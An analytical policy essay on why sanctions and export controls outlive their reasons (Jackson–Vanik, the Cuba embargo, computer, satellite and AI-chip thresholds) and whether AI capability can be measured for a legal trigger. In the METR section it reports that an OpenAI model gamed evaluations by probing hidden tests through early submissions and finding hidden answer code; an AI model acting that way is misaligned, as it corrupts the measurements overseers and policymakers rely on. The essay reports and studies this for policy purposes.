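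By contrast, American anti-dumping duties lapsed unless somebody asked to keep them, so the ones nobody defended all ended. Jackson–Vanik continues unless Congress acts. This is about as close a comparison as this kind of evidence allows, although an agency handles the duties and a legislature handles Jackson–Vanik. Congress is less likely to forget chip controls, because they affect billions of dollars of sales. But the parts that matter least to large companies, such as limits on sales to small countries, could easily linger in the same way.

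One argument for keeping the amendment is that the threat of higher tariffs gives American officials something to bargain with. In 2020 two campaign groups urged the Senate to press for an end to Tajikistan's certification because human rights there were getting worse. However, the legal test concerns only emigration, so officials could not easily justify withdrawing a certification over other abuses. Keeping the amendment also weakens future offers. Kazakhstan met the condition almost three decades ago without being released, so other governments would have reason to doubt the next American promise to lift a restriction in return for compliance.

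### Cuba since 1962

President Kennedy formalised the embargo on Cuba in February 1962. The United States had already restricted trade after Fidel Castro's government nationalised American property, and Kennedy's proclamation cited Cuba's alignment with Soviet and Chinese communism. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials pointed to Cuban troops in Africa and Cuban support for revolutionaries in Latin America. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and its subsidies to Cuba ended, so the military danger largely disappeared.

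Congress responded by widening the trade restrictions in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992. In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to an exile group, and within weeks Congress passed the Helms–Burton Act. According to Legal 500's *OFAC Issues New Cuba Sanctions Program And Amends The CACR* (2026), the declared aim since then has been to replace the dictatorship with a representative democracy.

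Helms–Burton wrote the embargo into statute, along with the conditions for ending it. The president may begin to suspend the embargo once Cuba has a transitional government that excludes Fidel and Raúl Castro and has legalised political activity, freed political prisoners, dissolved the state security department and promised free elections within 18 months. The president may end the embargo only when an elected government is in power. Until then, a president can loosen individual regulations, as Obama did, but cannot abolish the embargo without Congress.

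The embargo's conditions are unusually precise. An observer can tell whether a government has freed its political prisoners or held an election, which avoids a problem that bothered the designers of capability triggers. But the conditions all concern Cuba's political system. If an American president decided that the embargo was strengthening the Cuban government or driving it towards China, the law would not let him lift it for that reason. A law on chips could repeat this mistake by allowing sales to China only once Beijing had met some political demand. The control would then stay in place even if AI progress stalled or Chinese factories no longer needed American technology.

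Each year the president also has to renew his powers over Cuba under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. When Congress limited the act to wartime in 1977, it let existing restrictions continue if the president found each year that they served the national interest. Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Biden and Trump all made that finding, and Cuba is now the only country left under the act, according to América TeVé's *Trump toma una nueva decisión sobre Cuba*. Obama made it even while restoring diplomatic relations. Letting the powers lapse would not have ended the embargo, which Helms–Burton had written into law, and might have weakened his authority to grant exceptions.

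The latest renewal, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2026), runs until 14 September 2027. It fits on one page and gives no reason beyond the national interest. Its key sentence matches the one in the 2025 notice of the same title, although American policy towards Cuba changed dramatically between the two.

In January 2026 the Trump administration began restricting oil shipments to Cuba. Fuel ran short, prices jumped, and the whole country lost power three times in March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* describes the goal as political and economic liberalisation, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel. On 1 May Trump ordered new sanctions over repression and threats to American security, in the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on Those Responsible for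 Repression in Cuba* (2026). The order relies on a separate emergency he had declared under IEEPA in January. New regulations that took effect on 30 September cover companies in important sectors of the Cuban economy and foreign banks that handle significant transactions for sanctioned people. The Treasury also tightened the older rules and withdrew several long-standing exceptions.

Whether the embargo has outlived its reason is open to dispute. Cuba is no longer a Soviet ally, but it is still a one-party state that has not paid for the property it took, and people who want to punish or change such a government can defend the embargo on those grounds. The expectation that pressure would soon bring the government down was plainly wrong. Supporters can always reply that the embargo needs more time or more pressure, and after 64 years there is still no agreed result that would count against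 them. If legislators wrote down in advance what they expected a chip control to achieve and by when, its supporters would find that reply harder to give.

### Which explanations fit

The two cases support some common explanations of long-lived restrictions better than others.

Both restrictions lasted partly because they acquired new purposes. Critics of China used the Jackson–Vanik votes to complain about trade deficits, and the objection to Cuba changed from its Soviet alliance to its lack of democracy. A new purpose can be a good one, but when a policy was based on a forecast, the danger is that evidence about the forecast stops mattering. If officials adopted chip controls because they expected superintelligence soon, and later defended them as a response to Chinese trade practices, even a long plateau in AI would not prompt a review.

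**Concentrated supporters** have done much to keep the Cuba embargo in place. Many Cuban Americans live in Florida, which for decades was the most closely contested large state in presidential elections, and many have cared more about the embargo than other voters do. Helms–Burton added another group of supporters by letting Americans sue companies that use property Cuba took from them, although presidents suspended that right until 2019. Concentrated support doesn't explain why Jackson–Vanik still applies to Kazakhstan, since the main organised interest in that case wants repeal.

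Bargaining value helps to explain why Congress took 18 years to release Russia from Jackson–Vanik. Moscow wanted the release, and members of Congress could attach conditions to it. But Congress could have enacted the Magnitsky sanctions without tying them to the release, so the delay looks more like neglect followed by opportunism than a patient strategy.

The agencies that administer these two restrictions do not appear to be defending them to protect their own work. The State Department has prepared the regular compliance findings under Jackson–Vanik since 2003, and its senior officials now support repeal for Central Asia. The Treasury office that runs the Cuba sanctions has many other programmes and would survive without this one.

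Both restrictions outlasted their reasons mainly because they are legally hard to end. Only Congress can release a country from Jackson–Vanik, and only Congress can end the Cuba embargo before the conditions in Helms–Burton are met. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would be easier to lift, because BIS could redefine which chips it covers once the freeze ended.

### Higgs's ratchet and its critics

The economist Robert Higgs gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of American government through two world wars and the Depression. In each crisis the government took on new powers. It gave up many of them afterwards, but kept more power than it would have had without the crisis. Some of the laws and agencies survived, along with the groups that benefited from them. Higgs especially emphasized a change in beliefs. People who had lived under wartime controls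 came to see a larger government as normal, so they resisted the next expansion less.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea of a general ratchet in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They write about civil liberties, where American governments lifted many wartime restrictions once the danger had passed. They argue that ratchet theorists rarely identify a mechanism that would push policy in only one direction. Institutions that are slow to change should be slow to tighten restrictions as well as to loosen them. A measure may also survive a crisis because people discovered that it was useful.

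Two restrictions that ended in early 1994 help to test these claims. CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, kept a common list of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. Each member could veto another's request for an exception. After the Soviet Union fell, the allies saw less reason to give up these sales, and they closed the committee on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, lets each government make its own licensing decisions without a veto from the others. The controls became much weaker but did not disappear, roughly as Higgs would predict. But the committee itself closed within three years of the Soviet collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a strong ratchet.

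The US embargo on Vietnam began with the North in 1964 and covered the whole country from 1975. It rested on the same 1917 act as the Cuban embargo, and successive presidents renewed it in the same way. By the early 1990s Vietnam had withdrawn its troops from Cambodia and was helping to search for missing Americans, and companies wanted to invest there. In January 1994 the Senate voted 62 to 38 to urge President Clinton to lift the embargo, and he did so on 3 February. Other restrictions took longer to end. Vietnam needed Jackson–Vanik waivers from 1998 until Congress exempted it from the amendment as it joined the WTO, and the ban on arms sales lasted until 2016.

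In 1994 the United States had embargoes with the same legal basis on two communist states, Vietnam and Cuba, and the president could end either one. Clinton ended the embargo on Vietnam that year. In 1996 the Helms–Burton Act took away the president's power to end the one on Cuba. The law is only part of the reason the Cuban embargo lasted longer, since Cuba also had powerful opponents in Florida and offered American business less. Still, when Obama decided in 2014 that isolating Cuba had failed, he could reopen an embassy but could not end the embargo.

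The Jackson–Vanik record also fits neither theory completely. Congress eventually released 12 of the 17 compliant countries, which counts against a ratchet that only tightens. But the law contains the kind of one-way mechanism that Posner and Vermeule ask for. The president can withdraw a country's normal tariffs by declining to renew a waiver, while permanent release requires a bill passed by both houses and signed by the president. Such a ratchet depends on how a particular statute is written, so the drafters of a chip control can decide whether to include one.

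### What ends sanctions

Case studies tend to cover restrictions that lasted long enough to become famous. Statistical studies cover more cases, but some of those sanctions have not ended yet, and leaving them out would understate how long sanctions last. Researchers therefore estimate the chance that a sanction ends in a particular year if it has lasted until then. The Jackson–Vanik figures above are a simple version of this estimate.

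Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam applied this method to 47 cases in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (2004). They found that sanctions were more likely to end after a change of leader in a non-democratic country, but that a change of leader in a democracy made no clear difference. In *Ending Economic Sanctions* (2001), Han Dorussen and Jongryn Mo argue that a government may want domestic groups to profit from sanctions, or voters to punish it for backing down, because this convinces the other side that it will not give in. The same commitment later makes the sanctions hard to lift, even when lifting them would benefit the country.

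Cuba is an exception to the first finding. Raúl Castro replaced his brother as president in 2008 and Díaz-Canel replaced Raúl in 2018, but neither change ended the embargo. A new leader can make a new bargain only if the other government is free to accept it, and the Helms–Burton Act leaves an American president little to offer.

Most sanctions aim to change what another government does, so the target can help to end them by changing its behavior. Chip controls, by contrast, are meant to slow China's progress in AI, and no concession from Beijing would show that they were no longer needed. That evidence would have to come from developments in AI or in Chinese chipmaking, and someone in Washington would need both the authority and a reason to act on it.

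## Do technical thresholds keep up? Computers, satellites and AI chips

A fixed limit on computing power becomes stricter as technology improves, whereas an embargo on Cuba covers much the same trade from one year to the next. If exporters need a licence for any computer above a certain speed, ordinary machines gradually come under the rule as they get faster. Officials therefore have to keep raising the limit to cover the same part of the market.

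In the late 1990s many members of Congress feared that American computers and satellites were helping China improve its weapons. Congress still let the president raise the limit on computers after reporting to it, but it made the control on satellites a rule that only a new law could change. BIS has so far set the limits on AI chips itself.

### Counting theoretical operations

The old measure of a computer's power was its composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, sets out the calculation. An exporter calculated each processing element's arithmetic speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers handled, and combined the results for the whole machine. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. GAO's *Export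 Controls* (1998) pointed out that a higher figure meant more raw power but not necessarily better performance on a particular task.

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where officials saw a risk of military use. The table gives that tier's limits in MTOPS, using dates from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) and a Commerce Department report, *High Performance Computers* (2002). The 1992 and 1994 figures defined a "supercomputer". Supercomputers faced the strictest rules, but exporters to China also needed licences for some slower machines.

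| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | Fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 1992 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | February 1994 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | early 1996 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
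| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, but unevenly. For military buyers it stayed at 2,000 MTOPS for four years, then rose 95-fold in just over two years. By 2004 new desktop computers had reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a law that fixed the limit at 2,000 would eventually have required licences for office computers.

### Congress adds a waiting period

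In 1997 American officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which had bought it without an export licence. Russia had also obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre. That November Congress tightened the export rules in the defence act for fiscal 1998.

Under the law reprinted in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, exporters had to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If the head of any of these agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

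The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report. The report had to address three questions:

- Could buyers get comparable computers from other countries?
- What military uses could the computers have?
- How would those uses affect American security?

Congress could stop the new level only by passing a law. In October 2000 it shortened the waiting period to 60 days.

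The rules on countries favoured restriction. The president could add a country to the list at once, but had to wait 120 days after a report to remove one. The act barred him from removing nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which included China and Russia.

Because of the waiting period, the August 2000 increase did not raise the level for advance notice to 28,000 MTOPS until 28 February 2001. By then President Clinton had announced the next increase, which took effect on 20 March, so the 28,000 level lasted 20 days.

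But the wait that Congress added was short enough to do little harm. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 26 per cent faster in six months and 8 per cent faster in two. Over four years without a change to the threshold, they become more than six times as fast. The delay before a president decided to act therefore mattered much more than the wait that followed.

In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because he thought no meaningful standard for them existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House refused to repeal that law, by 217 votes to 207.

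### Raising the limit on industry's word

GAO, which had to review each of the president's reports, repeatedly found them inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) concluded that the rise to 85,000 MTOPS was poorly justified. The president's report covered other countries' ability to link smaller machines into powerful clusters, but it omitted some important military uses and did not assess the effect on security.

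The next increase rested on a forecast that proved wrong. In December 2001 the administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies. When GAO contacted them for its report *Export Controls* (2002), only the American firm Unisys was making such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to.

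Defense officials told GAO that the prediction came from computer industry representatives, who had warned that large numbers of these servers would reach the market and that American companies would lose the Chinese market to foreign competitors. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply. Its own data suggested that American companies had little to lose by waiting, since in 2001 it received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, including six for China.

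The administration also said little about military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs, and a 2001 Energy Department study had found that even 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The officials who prepared the report told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on the computers' military uses.

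The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but defended the decision, arguing that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. GAO added that clusters could be difficult to operate without the manufacturer's software.

GAO was right about the market in 2002, but its fear that acting alone would damage cooperation with allies looks exaggerated. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the Wassenaar Arrangement's common limit was still 28,000. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the other members agreed to 190,000 in December 2002, and the bureau applied the new common limit a year later. The president's forecast seems to have been early but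 not completely mistaken.

### Ten years to replace the measure

Officials could change the MTOPS threshold within months, but they took more than ten years to replace MTOPS itself. In November 1995, Stanford University researchers concluded in a study for the Commerce and Defense departments that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. By 2001 GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had all recommended dropping it, but they could not agree on a replacement. CSIS thought no single number could capture the power of a modern system, while supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect standard was better than none.

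The law was another obstacle, because Congress had written the old measure into the 1997 act. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in statute. Congress never made that change, but the administration adopted a new measure in 2006, after winning the agreement of the other Wassenaar members and sending Congress the usual report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two flaws in MTOPS. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors now performed in large quantities for video and sound, so it could overstate a computer's scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and had more military value.

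The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. A processor's score is the number of these operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. A computer's score is the sum of its processors' scores. The limit was 0.75, so a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

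This removed controls on many common machines and kept them on specialised ones. GAO concluded in June 2006 that the president's report had again failed to address all three questions fully. The formula suited the scientific computing of its time, but developers now train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the formula does not count. BIS therefore needed another measure when it began to control AI chips.

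### Fifteen years on the munitions list

In 1996 Clinton moved the remaining commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive controls. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, then came under suspicion of helping China improve its rockets after launches of American-built satellites failed. Congress reversed Clinton's policy in the defence act for fiscal 1999, as Khawam notes.

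From March 1999 the State Department licensed all commercial satellites and their specialised parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The act set no performance limit that officials could raise as technology spread. An old communications satellite for an ally fell under the same regulations as a new weapon, and the president had no authority to return satellites to their earlier controls.

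American manufacturers lost market share in the following years. Estimates vary because some are based on orders and others on revenue, but most put the American share of the commercial market at around two-thirds or more in the late 1990s and between about 40 and 50 per cent in the next decade. ITAR gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American suppliers, because a single American part could bring a European satellite under the rules, and its owner would then need the US government's permission to launch it from China.

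The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and its French predecessor responded with an "ITAR-free" satellite, designed without controlled American parts. China launched several from 2005 onwards. Thales Alenia Space discontinued the product in 2013, after the American supplier Aeroflex admitted that it had wrongly treated some parts as exempt from ITAR. Until then, the rule had given European suppliers a selling point and had not stopped China from launching Western satellites. China also began exporting satellites of its own design in 2007.

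It is harder to say how much of the lost market share ITAR caused. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after Congress changed the rule, and satellite orders fell with it. A weak euro made European satellites cheaper around 2000, and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers. The market is also so small that a few large contracts can change annual shares considerably. Much of the evidence came from companies that wanted the rule repealed. The "ITAR-free" satellites show that American suppliers lost some business because of ITAR, but not that ITAR caused most of the decline.

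The House passed a bill in 2009 that would have let the president take satellites off the munitions list again, but it did not become law. In April 2012 the Defense and State departments reported to Congress that most communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites could safely leave the list. The defence act for fiscal 2013 restored that authority but kept a ban on exports to China. BIS and the State Department published the new rules in May 2014, and most took effect that November, more than 15 years after satellites were moved onto the list.

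The departments corrected the new rules much faster. In January 2017 they raised a limit on imaging satellites, for the width of the telescope's opening, from 35 to 50 centimetres. The change took less than three years and didn't need a vote in Congress.

### Chips built to fit under the limits

Under the October 2022 rule on AI chips, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

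Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia reduced the chip's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left its computing power unchanged and sold it in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in a similar way. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The slower link made training less efficient but did not prevent it.

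In October 2023 BIS removed the condition on link speed and based the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Let *M* be the number of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. Then

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

The formula includes the 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with advanced processes.

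The density limits prevent another workaround, in which a company divides a powerful processor into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and reconnects them in a data centre. For data-centre chips, the limits had this combined effect:

| TPP | Density at which the controls applied |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
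| 4,800 or more | Any |

Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. It can perform about 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The H20 therefore fell in the second row, 32 TPP short of the third row and its stricter limit. Nvidia had based it on the H100 design and switched off much of the computing capacity without making the chip smaller, which kept the density low.

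Nvidia announced two other chips for China at the same time, each just below a different limit. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 and a density just below 3.2. The L2 was too dense for the second row, but its TPP of about 1,540 put it in the first.

The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, so it was much worse for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and its link, whose speed BIS no longer limited, was more than twice as fast as the H800's. This made it useful for running trained models, which often depends more on moving data than on calculation. BIS had found for the second time that its limits left out a feature that mattered, and in April 2025 the government restricted the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. The government reversed itself in July.

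The limits also have a different purpose from the old computer thresholds. In September 2022 Sullivan said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that it should keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit fits that aim because, as chips improve, the permitted ones fall further behind the best without a new rule. The 4,800 limit was about 30 per cent of the H100's TPP but only about 13 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's later B200. A fixed limit makes sense if a large lead in AI is worth the lost sales, but if AI progress levels off, the limit becomes more restrictive while the reason for it weakens.

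### How long each correction took

| Correction | Direction | Time taken | Who outside the administration could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher computer limits, 1999–2002 | Looser | Two to six months from announcement | Congress, by passing a law |
| New measure for computers, 2006 | Mostly looser | More than ten years from the Stanford study | Any Wassenaar member, for the common list |
| Satellites put on the munitions list, 1999 | Tighter | About three years from Clinton's 1996 decision | Either house |
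| Satellites allowed off the list, 2014 | Looser | More than 15 years from the transfer | Either house |
| A800 and H800 restricted, 2023 | Tighter | About a year from the first limits | Congress, by passing a law |
| H20 restricted, 2025 | Tighter | About 17 months from the chip's announcement | Congress, by passing a law |

Computers and satellites are worth comparing because the same Congress passed laws on both within a year, with China in mind. By March 2002 the president had raised the limit on computers for military buyers 95-fold, while every commercial satellite was still on the munitions list. The legal difference explains only part of this, because computers also improved faster and became household goods, and satellites had been at the centre of a scandal. But even after the Defense and State departments had concluded that many satellites could safely come off the list, the president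 could not remove them until Congress passed a new law.

The executive branch's speed helped only when the information it acted on was good. The administration got its wrong forecast about Itanium servers from companies that wanted to sell computers to China. A statute would have prevented that mistake, but it would eventually have kept ordinary computers under export controls too. With AI chips, Nvidia had a compliant chip ready within about a month of each rule, and BIS then needed a year or more to respond. A 24-month freeze like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act would last longer than either of those gaps, so a mistake in the definitions could do more damage unless BIS could still tighten the controls by other means.

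The 1997 computer law offers a compromise between freezing limits and giving the executive full discretion. The president could change a limit without a vote in Congress, but he had to wait and report his reasons, which auditors then checked. But the new limit took effect even if the report left out most of what the law required. GAO suggested in 2002 that Congress consider requiring full compliance before the executive could change the limit again. A similar rule for AI chips would let BIS keep adjusting the thresholds, but BIS could not loosen them until it had assessed what Chinese factories could supply and what the chips would add to China's military power.

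## Can AI progress be measured well enough to set off a trigger?

An exporter could calculate a computer's MTOPS score from its specifications before selling it. AI capability is harder to measure because nobody can work it out from a model's design. Evaluators have to give the model tasks and count how many it completes. The result depends on which tasks they choose, what software they run the model in and how they treat cheating, so these choices would have legal consequences under a capability trigger.

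### How METR estimates a time horizon

AI models soon score close to the maximum on most tests. Researchers then replace the tests with harder ones whose scores aren't comparable, so the scores don't show a long-term trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring every task on one scale, the time a skilled human takes to complete it.

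METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the model's time horizon and *k* a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's chance of success is

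1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes several times faster than a human.

To locate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. The collection METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which took humans eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the collection "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.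 In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new results on 20 November under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

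Suppose Congress had set a trigger at 31 hours, the level calculated earlier for a chip control that takes six months to adopt and another 18 months to work. From May to November, METR could not have shown reliably whether any model had reached that level. By the time METR had longer tasks, at least one model had apparently reached it.

### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools. In one task, Sol used its early submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

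| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Trigger at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Met |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, and Congress could write that rule into a trigger. But a model that cheated on a task it could have completed honestly would then score too low, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have less reason to train its models not to cheat. The usual scoring also put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An official who saw only that score might have concluded that progress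 had stalled.

METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI had supplied. That was reasonable, but a trigger is meant to detect departures from the trend, so officials can't assume that the trend has continued.

### The same model at 63 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A model plays them through a harness, software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long records of play. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9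 per cent with the other, so only the second result would meet a trigger set at 80 per cent.

The harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's preferred conditions, 34 points above its best standard score.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its records raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The company also pointed out that Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, yet scored only 7.8 per cent in the official test. OpenAI gains from tests that favour its models, but its argument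 is sound because customers use the models with these settings.

Officials who want to know what a model can do should therefore look at its score in the developer's harness. To track progress, they need to compare scores from the same harness. TNW admits that it joined other outlets in comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. That is still an enormous rise for models released a few months apart, and a trigger at 50 per cent would have given almost no warning. ARC Prize says that a near-perfect score does not prove that a model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow scope.

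### Three growth rates in one table

A trigger has to go off early enough for the control to take effect in time, so officials also need to know how fast capability is growing. METR's January table gives three doubling times, each calculated from a different set of models. The last column of the table below applies each doubling time to the earlier example of a control that takes 18 months to take effect and has to be effective before AI can complete a 2,000-hour project.

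| Models included | Doubling time | Highest trigger that leaves 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 290 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 110 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 28 hours |

The choice of starting year changes the trigger tenfold. The shorter doubling times may be the better guide, because progress seems to have sped up. In an April report listed in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

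But the choice of tasks affects the growth rate too. For models since 2023, METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the new set gives 131. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A trigger could still work if the measure were always wrong by the same factor, but the revision moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions.

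### Why training compute is an imperfect proxy

Training compute, which the EU's AI Act uses, avoids some of these problems. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the figure doesn't depend on which test questions are chosen. But developers have found ways to improve models without using more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason, where additional compute was bringing larger gains. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, but a trigger based on compute would not have reflected the improvement in capability.

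In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found the same pattern across the industry in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from about 5 to 25 per cent that year, largely without bigger training runs. Models can also do better by using more compute when they answer, and measures of training compute don't include this. Xavier concludes that rules tied to training scale alone are likely to be incomplete.

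Compute has a further drawback as a trigger for chip controls, because those controls work by limiting China's compute. The amount of compute used in Chinese training runs can show whether the controls are having an effect, but not whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify them.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity during initial training would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, but it would miss improvements from later stages of training, which have recently mattered most.

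### When laboratories measure themselves

Anthropic has a threshold that resembles a capability trigger. The company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place before AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company said its models had not reached this point. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, after reading METR's November assessment, thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold.

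METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and above it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration that METR credited mainly to AI. Mowshowitz says the acceleration is clear only if the data include models that Anthropic has not released. A trigger based on public models could have missed it.

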